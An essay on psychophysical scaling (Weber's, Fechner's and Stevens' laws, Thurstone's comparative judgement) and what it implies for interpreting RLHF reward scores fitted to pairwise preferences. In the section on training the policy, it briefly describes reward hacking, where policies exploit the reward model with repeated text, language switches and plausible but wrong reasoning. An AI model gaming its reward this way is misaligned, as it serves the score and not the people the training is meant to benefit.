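# Fechner's and Stevens' laws in human preference judgements, and what they imply for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

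## Background: from choices between two responses to a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of which response is better. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as consoling a friend or explaining a tax form. Developers collect comparisons between responses and fit a second network, the reward model, to them. The reward model gives any response a single numerical score, and developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

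The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which models first imitate example answers, then learn from preferences, and then practise on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is the main method in the second stage, where it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

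Whether the reward model's score can be read as a measurement of quality depends on how people's choices relate to the quality they perceive. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, have long argued about a very similar problem.

### How a comparison becomes a label

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. One well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, and every pair went into the training data as a comparison. In a ranking of nine, the top response's win over the second is recorded with the same label as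 its win over the ninth.

In many interfaces, raters record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Some use a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, so raters had to choose one response. Yet according to Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, almost everyone discards the grades before training and keeps only "chosen" and "rejected". Raters sometimes score a single response, say from 1 to 5, but developers mostly keep these ratings as side information.

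Raters pick one response even when both are wrong or both are excellent, so the chosen response isn't necessarily good. Raters also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A single label is therefore a bit like one toss of a weighted coin. With many labels, we can estimate the weighting, or choice probability, which is the share of comparisons in which one response wins.

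### Fitting the reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that turns the network's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number, the reward. According to Lambert's slides, that number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen.

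To get numbers out of choices, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets A's chance of beating B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

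The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, because the log-odds of that choice equal r_A − r_B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 makes the odds about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and a lead of 3 makes them about 20 to 1, or 95%.

Training then needs a penalty for bad predictions, the loss. For each label it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

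loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, explains that the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the other. A confident mistake raises the loss above log 2 by much more than a confident correct prediction lowers it.

| Lead of A over B | Chance that A wins | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
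|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 73% chance that A wins, so training pulls the score difference towards log(73/27), or about 1. In general, minimising this loss adjusts the model's win probabilities to match the win rates in the data (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025), so a fitted reward difference is the log-odds of a win rate.

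The same change in win rate moves the fitted difference in scores more when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. Going from 50 wins in 100 to 52 moves the difference by 0.08, while going from 95 to 97 moves it by 0.53. If all 100 raters choose A, a larger difference always fits that result better, so the fitted value depends on the rest of the data and the length of training.

Real datasets almost never contain 100 verdicts on one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous language models. The Arena data it cites held 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a reward-model dataset, a response is typically compared only once, with one other response. That is too little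 data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to learn which features of a text go with winning. A prediction of 73% for one pair is therefore a claim about similar pairs. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on, roughly the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

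Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, which changed no choice probability. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt and fit the data equally well, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a reward of 2 for a poem equals a reward of 2 for a piece of code.

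For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, advises judging a reward model by its predictions on unseen comparisons and its later effects, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Practice is looser. For example, the report on the *Nemotron-Cascade* reasoning models (2025) describes a reward model fitted to human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula and treats its score as a proxy for the quality of a response.

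### Training the policy

Practitioners call the language model being trained the policy. It generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a constraint, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and gives high scores to some texts that no rater would like. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

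Most developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice, training compares how likely the current policy is to write a given response with how likely the starting model was to write it. A response that the starting model would hardly ever have produced incurs a large charge. The policy then maximises

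average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where developers choose β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to raise the reward.

The size of reward differences matters under the penalised objective. The order of the scores is enough to pick the better of two responses, and Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. The penalised objective, however, averages rewards over many prompts and balances them against drift, so a gain of 2 on one prompt offsets a loss of 1 on each of two others. This trade-off makes sense only if a point of reward means the same thing on every prompt.

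### What kind of scale a reward is

The argument about which numbers allow this sort of arithmetic is older than machine learning. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed. One of them held that any quantitative law linking sensation to stimulus was "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until someone explained what adding sensations together means. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without making the scale less useful.

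An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 9 to 10, and any renumbering that preserved the order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*). A ratio scale also has a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches.

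A reward has no true zero, so a response that scores 4 is not twice as good as one that scores 2. If the Bradley–Terry curve describes the choices well, rewards do form an interval scale of something, since equal differences stand for equal log-odds of winning. Calling it an interval scale of perceived quality, meaning how good a response seems to a rater before any label or number, takes a further assumption. Stevens required an interval scale to rest on some procedure for finding out when two intervals are equal. The standard labelling task contains no such procedure, because nobody asks the rater whether A's lead over B is as large as C's lead over D. (The graded answers come closer, and those are what developers usually throw away.)

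Stevens warned that averaging ordinal numbers introduces error to the extent that the steps between them are unequal. This matters for reward scores because policy training maximises their average.

### Just-noticeable differences, and the question about quality

Psychophysics has its own unit based on choices, the just-noticeable difference (JND). It is the smallest change that a person detects at a set rate, for example in 75% of forced choices. Suppose a person judges many times which of two weights is heavier, where the first is always 100 grams and the second varies. When both weigh 100 grams, the person picks the second about half the time. As the second gets heavier, the share of trials in which the person picks it rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%. If the curve reaches 75% at 102 grams, the JND is 2 grams. The 75% is a convention, and a higher rate would give a larger JND.

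The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time when the scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. A reward gap of 1.1 therefore corresponds to one JND, whether both responses are poor or both are superb, because the model applies the same curve to every pair. In effect, the reward gap between two responses measures how reliably people tell them apart.

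The comparison data record only how often one response beats another, so a difference in reward may not measure how much better one response is, although developers read it that way. A 73% win rate for response A could come from a large difference in quality that raters judge inconsistently, or from a small one that they judge very consistently. It could also come from a split in taste, where 73 of 100 raters mildly prefer A and the other 27 strongly dislike it.

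On the usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, as Sun and colleagues describe it, each response has a fixed true value and each rater adds a personal bias to it. The model's formula follows if the difference between a rater's two biases has the same logistic distribution for every pair of responses. (A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead.) If that assumption fails because judgements vary more for some responses than for others, equal reward gaps need not reflect equal gaps in quality.

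Fechner's law and Stevens' power law both relate felt magnitude to physical intensity, which a written response does not have. In Fechner's law, felt magnitude grows as the logarithm of the intensity, and in Stevens' law it grows as the intensity raised to some exponent. A meter can measure the brightness of a lamp without anyone judging how bright it looks, but no instrument can measure the quality of an essay this way. A machine can count the essay's words, but that count does not measure quality. Neither law can therefore explain why the same improvement might impress people less in a strong response than in a weak one.

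The laws about light and sound therefore apply to written responses only by analogy or through the noise in people's judgements. The connection through noise doesn't require a physical scale. If judgements of strong responses vary more than judgements of weak ones, then for the same difference in perceived quality, the better response will win less often when both are strong. A reward model that fits those win rates accurately will underestimate the difference between the strong responses.

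## Fechner's and Stevens' laws: how felt magnitude grows with intensity

### Weber's law

In the 1830s and 1840s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber asked people to compare pairs of weights and pairs of drawn lines. The smallest difference they could detect depended on the ratio between the two stimuli, rather than on the number of grams or millimetres separating them. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200. In its general form, Weber's law makes the just-noticeable difference a fixed fraction of the starting intensity:

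ΔS = k × S

Here S is the intensity, ΔS is the JND in the same physical units, and k is the Weber fraction, which is 0.02 for the weights just mentioned. Lubashevsky (2018), in *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties*, gives typical fractions of 0.04 for line length, 0.08 for brightness and 0.1 for loudness.

Weber's law is only roughly true. The Weber fraction tends to be larger for very faint stimuli, and a common fix is to add a constant to the right-hand side of the equation. For sounds, the JND grows a little more slowly than the intensity, roughly as S to the power 0.8 or 0.9. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (2025), a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found approximate agreement with the law on average, but individual estimates scattered widely on both sides. In a few studies, the animals did better at higher magnitudes.

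Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, emphasises that every quantity in Weber's law is physical. The person only reports whether two stimuli differ. One could therefore confirm the law to any precision without learning how heavy 100 grams feels, or whether adding 2 grams to 100 feels like as big a change as adding 4 grams to 200.

### Fechner's derivation

Gustav Fechner, a former student of Weber's, wanted to measure sensation itself. His *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) founded psychophysics and modelled the measurement of sensation on measuring length with a ruler. Near the end of his life, in *Über die psychischen Massprincipien und das Weber'sche Gesetz* (1887), he was still explaining that a magnitude made up of n equal parts is n times as large as each part, so any one part can serve as the unit. Sensations have no visible parts, so the textbook version of his argument uses JNDs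 as the equal parts.

Start at S₀, the faintest stimulus that a person can detect, and set the felt magnitude there to zero. One JND higher, the intensity is S₀ × (1 + k). After N JNDs it is

S = S₀ × (1 + k)^N

So far this is just Weber's law applied N times. The next step adds an assumption that psychologists call Fechner's postulate: every JND feels equally large, whatever the intensity. If each one adds an amount c to the sensation, the felt magnitude ψ after N of them is N × c. Solving the equation above for N then gives

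ψ = m × ln(S / S₀), where m = c / ln(1 + k)

With a Weber fraction of 0.02, going from 100 to 200 grams takes 35 JNDs, and so does going from 200 to 400 or from 400 to 800. Each doubling of the weight adds the same amount to how heavy it feels.

*Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* (2026) explains that if Weber's and Fechner's laws hold, a plot of people's choices against the logarithm of intensity (Fechner's scale) also has the same slope at every starting intensity. The Bradley–Terry model likewise assumes that a plot of choices against reward has the same slope at every starting reward.

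### Objections to the derivation, and a defence of Fechner

Most critics attacked a looser version of the derivation than the one above. It treats the JND as infinitely small and integrates dψ = (c/k) × dS/S. The physicist Elsas objected in 1886 that the result contradicts its starting point. Under the integrated formula, a single JND adds c × ln(1 + k)/k, which is slightly less than c. The shortfall is 1% for a Weber fraction of 0.02 and about 5% for a fraction of 0.1.

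Fechner replied that the equation applies only when the Weber fraction is small. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) write in *The Fechnerian Idea* that experimenters can always make it small by defining the JND with a choice rate just above 50%. The discrepancy then shrinks along with the JND.

In 1958 Luce and Edwards showed that the problem is more general. Suppose JNDs grow as the square root of intensity, so that ΔS = √S. If we set c to 1, Fechner's integration gives ψ = 2√S. On that scale the JND is 0.83 at an intensity of 1 and 0.98 at an intensity of 100, although the derivation assumed they were equal. Algom notes that this criticism concerns Fechner's method. Where Weber's law holds, the method Luce and Edwards preferred leads to the same logarithm.

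Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that the critics misread Fechner in any case. In their reconstruction, neither of the two derivations in the *Elemente* uses JNDs at all. Fechner started from a different principle, which he confusingly also called Weber's law: the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on the ratio of their intensities. Write the felt difference between a and b as F(b/a). Fechner also assumed that felt differences add up along a scale, so that the difference from a to c is the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to c. Together these give

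F(c/a) = F(b/a) + F(c/b)

The ratio c/a is the product of b/a and c/b, so F must turn multiplication into addition. The only well-behaved functions that do this are logarithms. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli had also derived a logarithm for the value of money without using thresholds, by assuming that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's existing wealth.

This derivation shows that Fechner's mathematics was sound, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether felt magnitude follows his law. It assumes the ratio principle, under which going from 100 to 200 grams feels like as big a change as going from 200 to 400, and Dzhafarov and Colonius themselves say that this principle is equivalent to the logarithmic law.

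Dzhafarov and Colonius most want to keep a more general procedure. At each intensity S, the experimenter measures how steeply the choice curve rises as the comparison stimulus moves away from the standard, and treats that steepness as the person's sensitivity. The felt difference between two stimuli is the sum of the sensitivities between them. If sensitivity falls as 1/S, the sum is a logarithm. If it falls more slowly, as 1/S^α with α between 0 and 1, the sum is a power function with exponent 1 − α, a possibility Fechner discussed in 1877. The procedure therefore works even when Weber's law fails. It still equates how easily people tell two stimuli apart with how different the stimuli feel, which is Fechner's postulate applied to very small differences.

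There is some evidence against that equation. If it were right, adding up the JNDs for two different sounds would predict how the loudness of each one grows. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020) reports that these predictions failed, which led some researchers to abandon Fechner's approach. Algom, who is sympathetic to Fechner, also reports that scales made by summing JNDs often fail consistency checks, both within one sense and across senses.

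Fechner assumed that each JND adds a fixed amount to the sensation. If it adds a fixed percentage instead (Ekman's law), Weber's law leads to a power function.

### Stevens' power law

S. S. Stevens thought experimenters should ask people directly how strong a sensation is, rather than infer it from thresholds. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter plays a tone, tells the listener to call its loudness 10, and then plays other tones. The listener gives each one a number in proportion to its loudness, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets 20 and one that seems half as loud gets 5. In magnitude production, the experimenter names a number and the listener turns a dial until the tone's loudness seems to match it.

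Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, summed up the results in the rule that "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios". In Fechner's law, equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation differences. If every doubling of the stimulus multiplies the sensation by the same factor, felt magnitude is a power function of intensity:

ψ = M × S^b

The constant M depends on the units, and the exponent b depends on the sense. An exponent below 1 means the sensation grows by a smaller factor than the stimulus (compression), and an exponent above 1 means it grows by a larger factor (expansion). The table gives some of the exponents that *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* (Poulton, 1967) collected from Stevens' publications, and the last column follows from them.

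| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light | 0.33 | feels 1.3 times as bright |
| Loudness (sound pressure, both ears) | 0.60 | feels 1.5 times as loud |
| Length of a line | 1.00 | looks twice as long |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | feels 2.7 times as heavy |
| Electric shock | 3.50 | feels 11 times as strong |

It takes about eight times as much light to make the patch look twice as bright, but only about 22% more current to make a shock feel twice as strong.

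Stevens applied the law only to questions of "how much", not to questions of "what kind" or "where". The quality of a written response is hard to classify this way. "How good is it?" sounds like a how-much question, but Stevens had in mind cases like loudness, where the body adds excitation to excitation, and a better essay isn't simply more of whatever a worse essay contains.

In cross-modality matching, people adjust one stimulus to match another instead of assigning numbers. For example, a person might adjust a light until it seems as bright as a tone seems loud. If loudness grows as sound pressure to the power 0.60, and brightness as light intensity to the power 0.33, the intensity of the matching light should grow as sound pressure to the power 0.60/0.33, or about 1.8. Doubling the sound pressure should then require about three and a half times as much light.

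Matches that follow a power function look like strong support for Stevens, but they would also turn up if Fechner were right about both senses. *Stevens versus Fechner*, a paper subtitled a plea for dismissal of the case, makes this point, and the algebra is short. Suppose loudness is m₁ × ln(S/S₀) and brightness is m₂ × ln(L/L₀). A person who makes the two equal sets the light so that

L/L₀ = (S/S₀)^(m₁/m₂)

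This is also a power function. The matches show how fast one sensation grows relative to another, and they are as consistent with both sensations growing as logarithms of intensity as with both growing as powers of it.

### Whether people's numbers can be trusted

The same argument applies to magnitude estimation if numbers are also something people perceive. Someone who answers "20" is matching the felt size of a number to the felt loudness of a tone. If both grow logarithmically, the answers will follow a power function of the sound's intensity even though loudness doesn't. Stevens treated the numbers as measures of sensation, a step that Algom says he never justified.

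Even if the power law is correct, the measured exponents may be wrong. Poulton cites a suggestion by the psychologist Fred Attneave that the felt size of a number grows roughly as the number raised to the power 0.4. A listener rating loudness would then have to exaggerate the numerical difference between two sounds to convey how different they felt, and the measured exponent would be 1/0.4, or 2.5, times the true one. *Stevens versus Fechner* arrives at the same factor. Dividing by 2.5 lowers the exponent for loudness from 0.60 to 0.24. The exponent for heaviness falls from 1.45 to 0.58, which would mean that felt heaviness grows more slowly than weight rather than faster. The exponent for electric shock stays above 1, at 1.4.

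Later researchers found a way to test how people use numbers without knowing the true sensation. They ask a person to make a tone twice as loud, and then to make the new tone three times as loud. If "two" and "three" mean what they mean in arithmetic, the final tone should match the one the person produces when asked to make the original six times as loud. *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* (Bernasconi and Seri, 2016) reports that this prediction has failed wherever researchers have tested it, including for loudness, brightness, duration and the size of circles.

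A weaker prediction, that the order of adjustments doesn't matter, has done better. People who adjust a stimulus until it seems twice as intense, and then three times as intense as that, tend to reach the same intensity as when they triple first and then double. So people seem to judge ratios consistently, though the numbers they attach to those ratios don't equal the ratios themselves.

The exponents also depend on the experiment. Poulton compared 21 of Stevens' exponents with the range of stimuli used to measure each one and found a rank correlation of −0.60, so wider ranges tended to give smaller exponents. Poulton calculated that the range alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the exponents. The brightness experiment covered a millionfold range of light and produced an exponent of 0.33, while the electric shock experiment covered only a threefold range of current and produced 3.5.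 These figures imply that people's numbers spanned a factor of about 95 for light and 47 for shock, which is only a twofold difference, even though the stimulus ranges differed by a factor of more than 300,000.

One explanation is that people spread their numbers over whatever they are shown. The psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian offered another, which Lubashevsky describes: all the senses have about the same maximum span of felt magnitude, and each one compresses or stretches its own range of stimuli to fit. The correlation across senses can't separate these explanations. Experiments on a single sense can, and there too a narrower range usually gives a larger exponent. The senses can't have changed between one session and the next, so at least part of the effect must come from how people answer. (Bernasconi and Seri caution that most of this evidence comes from group averages, and that the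 picture for individuals is less clear.)

Poulton also asked 305 people to give a number for the strongest sensation of some kind they could experience, such as the loudest noise or the most severe shock. Across eight senses, the rank correlation between these numbers and the exponents was only 0.15, though senses with larger exponents might be expected to reach higher numbers. Poulton concluded that the exponents predict little outside the experiments that produced them. That may be too harsh because, as Poulton acknowledges, the strongest sensation also depends on how strong a stimulus people meet in daily life.

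Stevens averaged many people's answers before fitting a curve, but individuals' exponents can differ by a factor of two under identical conditions, according to Marks (1974) in *On scales of sensation*. Bernasconi and Seri show mathematically why a power law will fit averaged answers better than individual ones, whether or not each person's answers follow it. So a good fit to a group average is weak evidence about the sensations of anyone in the group.

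### The same step at two intensities

Fechner's and Stevens' laws can disagree about how much larger one step in intensity feels than another of the same physical size. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 80 to 90 both add 10 units. Under Fechner's logarithm, their felt sizes are ln(20/10) = 0.69 and ln(90/80) = 0.12, so the lower step feels 5.9 times as large. Under Stevens' power law with an exponent of 0.5, they are √20 − √10 = 1.31 and √90 − √80 = 0.54, so the lower step feels only 2.4 times as large.

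| Felt magnitude grows as | Felt size of the step 10→20, relative to 80→90 |
|---|---|
| the logarithm | 5.9 |
| a power of 0.25 | 3.8 |
| a power of 0.5 | 2.4 |
| a power of 1 | 1.0 |
| a power of 1.5 | 0.4 |

As the exponent approaches zero, the ratio approaches the logarithm's 5.9, so a power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from Fechner's law, especially when answers vary as much as those above. At the other end of the table, exponents above 1 make the upper step feel larger than the lower one. A power law therefore implies diminishing returns only when its exponent is below 1, whereas a logarithm always implies them.

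The calculation assumes that the felt difference between two stimuli is one felt magnitude minus the other. Marks thought this was often false. A listener may call three sounds 1, 2 and 3 in loudness but deny that the two gaps are equal, because the middle sound seems more like the loudest than the softest. Marks collected published exponents for loudness and sorted them by method. When people judged how loud sounds were, the median exponent was 0.54. When they judged intervals, for example by finding the sound halfway between two others, the median was half that, 0.27.

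Marks concluded that people have two scales for each sense, one for magnitude and one for dissimilarity. In the table, halving the exponent from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ratio from 2.4 to 3.8. If people also have two such scales for written responses, the scores a rater gives to individual responses may not match the same rater's judgements of how much better one response is than another.

### Poor discrimination and flattened magnitude

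As Algom points out, Stevens accepted Weber's law but thought it irrelevant to the size of sensations well above threshold. His dispute with Fechner is therefore about how large sensations are, not how well people tell stimuli apart. Both camps accept that, with a Weber fraction of 0.02, the step from 10 to 20 contains 35 just-noticeable differences and the step from 80 to 90 contains about 6.

Fechner and Stevens disagree about how large a JND feels. Fechner assumed that every JND feels equally large, so he measured a felt difference by counting JNDs. But if felt magnitude grows as the square root of intensity, the 35 JNDs in the lower step add up to only 2.4 times the felt size of the 6 in the upper step. Each JND in the upper step takes a larger change in intensity, and it must also feel almost two and a half times as large as one in the lower step.

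Line length shows this most clearly. With a Weber fraction of 0.04, a person needs an extra 4 millimetres to notice a change in a 10-centimetre line, and an extra 4 centimetres for a one-metre line. Yet Stevens' exponent for length is 1, so an extra 10 centimetres adds as much felt length to the long line as to the short one. The exponent for heaviness is 1.45, so an extra 100 grams adds more felt heaviness when the starting weight is larger, even though the change is harder to detect. Anyone who doubts the numbers Stevens collected may also doubt these exponents, but detection thresholds can neither confirm nor refute them.

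Growing thresholds are therefore not evidence by themselves that felt magnitude is logarithmic. Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927) that data can confirm either Weber's law or Fechner's without confirming the other. The name "Weber–Fechner law" hides this by treating the two as one, which is why Algom wants psychologists to drop it. In the nineteenth century, Fechner took Weber's results to show how perception works. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) recounts that Wilhelm Wundt instead took them to show how judgement works, with people comparing two sensations by their ratio. On Wundt's reading, the sensations themselves could grow in direct proportion to the stimulus.

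The same distinction applies to written responses. If raters tell strong responses apart less reliably than weak ones, the reason may be that the strong responses seem closer together, or just that raters judge them less consistently.

Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024) try to reconcile the two laws in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*. They propose that a stimulus produces an internal response that varies from one occasion to the next, and that people's ratings of intensity reflect the average response. People notice a change in the stimulus only if it shifts the response by more than this noise, as the Simons Foundation's *Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United* (2024) explains. Under this proposal, a JND can grow with intensity because the average response flattens, because the noise increases, or both.

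## Judgement noise, and why pairwise choices cannot decide between the two laws

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of comparison on this kind of noise. The theory needs no physical scale, so it covers handwriting and English compositions as well as weights and sounds. In his theory, the perceived quality of a handwriting specimen varies around a typical value each time someone looks at it, and a person comparing two specimens picks whichever seems better at that moment. The standard deviation of a specimen's perceived quality, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is its judgement noise.

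Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, connected these quantities to choices with the equation

S_A − S_B = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

S is an item's typical perceived quality, σ is its judgement noise, and ρ is the correlation between the two items' fluctuations. If both perceived qualities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), so does their difference, and the square root is the standard deviation of that difference. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so the choice probability determines z, the number of standard deviations by which the average difference exceeds zero. This number is 0 if A wins half the time, 0.67 if A wins 75% of the time and 1.64 if A wins 95% of the time.

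The correlation ρ allows for anything that affects both judgements. A person in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, which makes ρ positive. Contrast between the specimens lowers ρ, because a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse.

In its full form the law has more unknowns than equations, since every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The last and simplest, Case V, sets ρ to zero and gives every item the same noise σ:

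S_A − S_B = 1.41 × σ × z

With σ as the unit of measurement, we can calculate differences in quality from choice probabilities. Thurstone recommended Case V, which assumes equal noise, only for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley–Terry model also assumes equal noise, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgement originally described one person who judges each pair many times, whereas preference datasets pool single judgements from many people. Thurstone thought the law would also work for a group, unless prejudice for or against some feature had split the group, because one bell curve describes a split group badly. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied Case V of the law to a group.

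### Items that are harder to judge than others

Thurstone noted in *Psychophysical Analysis* that beautiful but unusual handwriting, or a text in German script, may provoke more varied reactions than plain handwriting. Educational psychologists of the time built quality scales on the principle that differences noticed equally often are equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed with two examples that this principle fails when reactions to some items vary more than reactions to others.

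In one of them, specimens A and B are easy to judge and C is hard. B and C are equally good on average, and each wins half of their comparisons with the other. B beats A perhaps 90% or 95% of the time, but C beats A only 70% or 80% of the time, because people sometimes see very little merit in C. No set of scores with equal noise can reproduce this pattern, because B and C would need the same score to tie, and they would then beat A equally often.

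Pairwise choices can reveal unequal noise in some cases. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* proposes a criterion for deciding whether a dataset requires separate noise values for different items. The check requires each item to be compared many times with several others, which rarely happens in reward-model datasets.

In the other example, the noise grows with quality. Specimens A, B and C have typical qualities of 4, 6 and 9, with noise of 2, 3 and 4.5. B then beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B 71% of the time. Anyone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal, although the second is one and a half times as large.

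Comparing A with C is a weak test for this mistake. With growing noise, C wins 84.5% of the time, while Case V, fitted to the other two pairs, predicts 86.6%. Detecting that discrepancy would take more than 1,000 comparisons of this pair, even if we knew the two 71% figures exactly. If the noise has a slightly different shape, there is no discrepancy.

### Ekman's law and Eisler's equivalence

In the last example the noise is always half the perceived quality. In the 1950s the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman proposed that noise generally grows in proportion to perceived magnitude, which is known as Ekman's law. Case VI of the law of comparative judgement combines Ekman's law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the perceived quality follows a bell curve. Judgements then scatter by a percentage of the perceived quality instead of a fixed amount.

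Eisler (1965), in *The Connection Between Magnitude and Discrimination Scales and Direct and Indirect Scaling*, found that Case V and Case VI are "fundamentally indistinguishable" by the method of paired comparisons. The algebra is short. In Case VI, the quality that a person perceives in A on one occasion is its typical value v_A multiplied by a random factor e^ε_A, where ε_A is normally distributed with the same spread for every item. A wins if

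v_A × e^ε_A > v_B × e^ε_B

Taking logarithms of both sides doesn't change which side is larger, so A wins if

ln v_A + ε_A > ln v_B + ε_B

This is Case V, with ln v as the perceived quality. The two cases therefore predict the same winner on every single occasion.

Suppose raters compare four responses, W, X, Y and Z. The table gives two accounts of how good each response seems. The brackets show the range that contains about two-thirds of the judgements.

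| Response | Equal noise (Case V) | Proportional noise (Case VI) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 (0 to 2) | 10 (5 to 20) |
| X | 2 (1 to 3) | 20 (10 to 40) |
| Y | 3 (2 to 4) | 40 (20 to 80) |
| Z | 4 (3 to 5) | 80 (40 to 160) |

On both accounts, each response beats the one just below it 76% of the time and the one two places below it 92% of the time, and Z beats W 98% of the time. Z's lead over Y is the same size as X's lead over W on the first account, but four times as large as X's lead on the second.

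Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the two accounts predict the same choices even with infinitely many comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons (2026)* examines whether comparisons can recover the weights a person gives to competing priorities. It likewise assumes that every comparison recurs infinitely often, so that any remaining uncertainty comes from the kind of data and not from the amount.

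Any transformation, not just the logarithm, leaves every winner unchanged if it keeps the perceived qualities in the same order and transforms the noise too. For example, we could stretch the bottom of the first scale and compress the top, so that Z's lead over Y became the smallest of all. The noise would then have to shrink as quality rose.

Thurstone dealt with this by defining the scale's spacing so that each item's perceived quality had a normal distribution. This definition favours the first account, since the noise in the second is log-normal. He also proposed checking whether the spacing worked out from one item's noise agreed with the spacing worked out from its neighbours'. Passing the check would show that some scale gives every item a normal distribution, but not that equal steps on that scale seem equally large to anyone. Thurstone himself called the scale "at best an artificial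 construct".

### What this means for Fechner and Stevens

Under Weber's law, people's choices between two weights depend only on the ratio of the weights. If the noise in felt heaviness is the same for every weight, felt heaviness must grow as the logarithm of weight, which is Fechner's law. If the noise is log-normal and proportional to felt heaviness, felt heaviness must grow as a power of weight, which is Stevens' law. Both combinations predict exactly the same choices.

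Choices don't determine Stevens' exponent either. With a Weber fraction of 0.02, an exponent of 1.45 fits the choices if judgements of heaviness scatter by about 3%, and an exponent of 0.58 fits equally well if the scatter is about 1.2%. Eisler therefore called the result of Case VI a logarithmic interval scale, meaning that raising all the magnitudes to the same power, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the fit.

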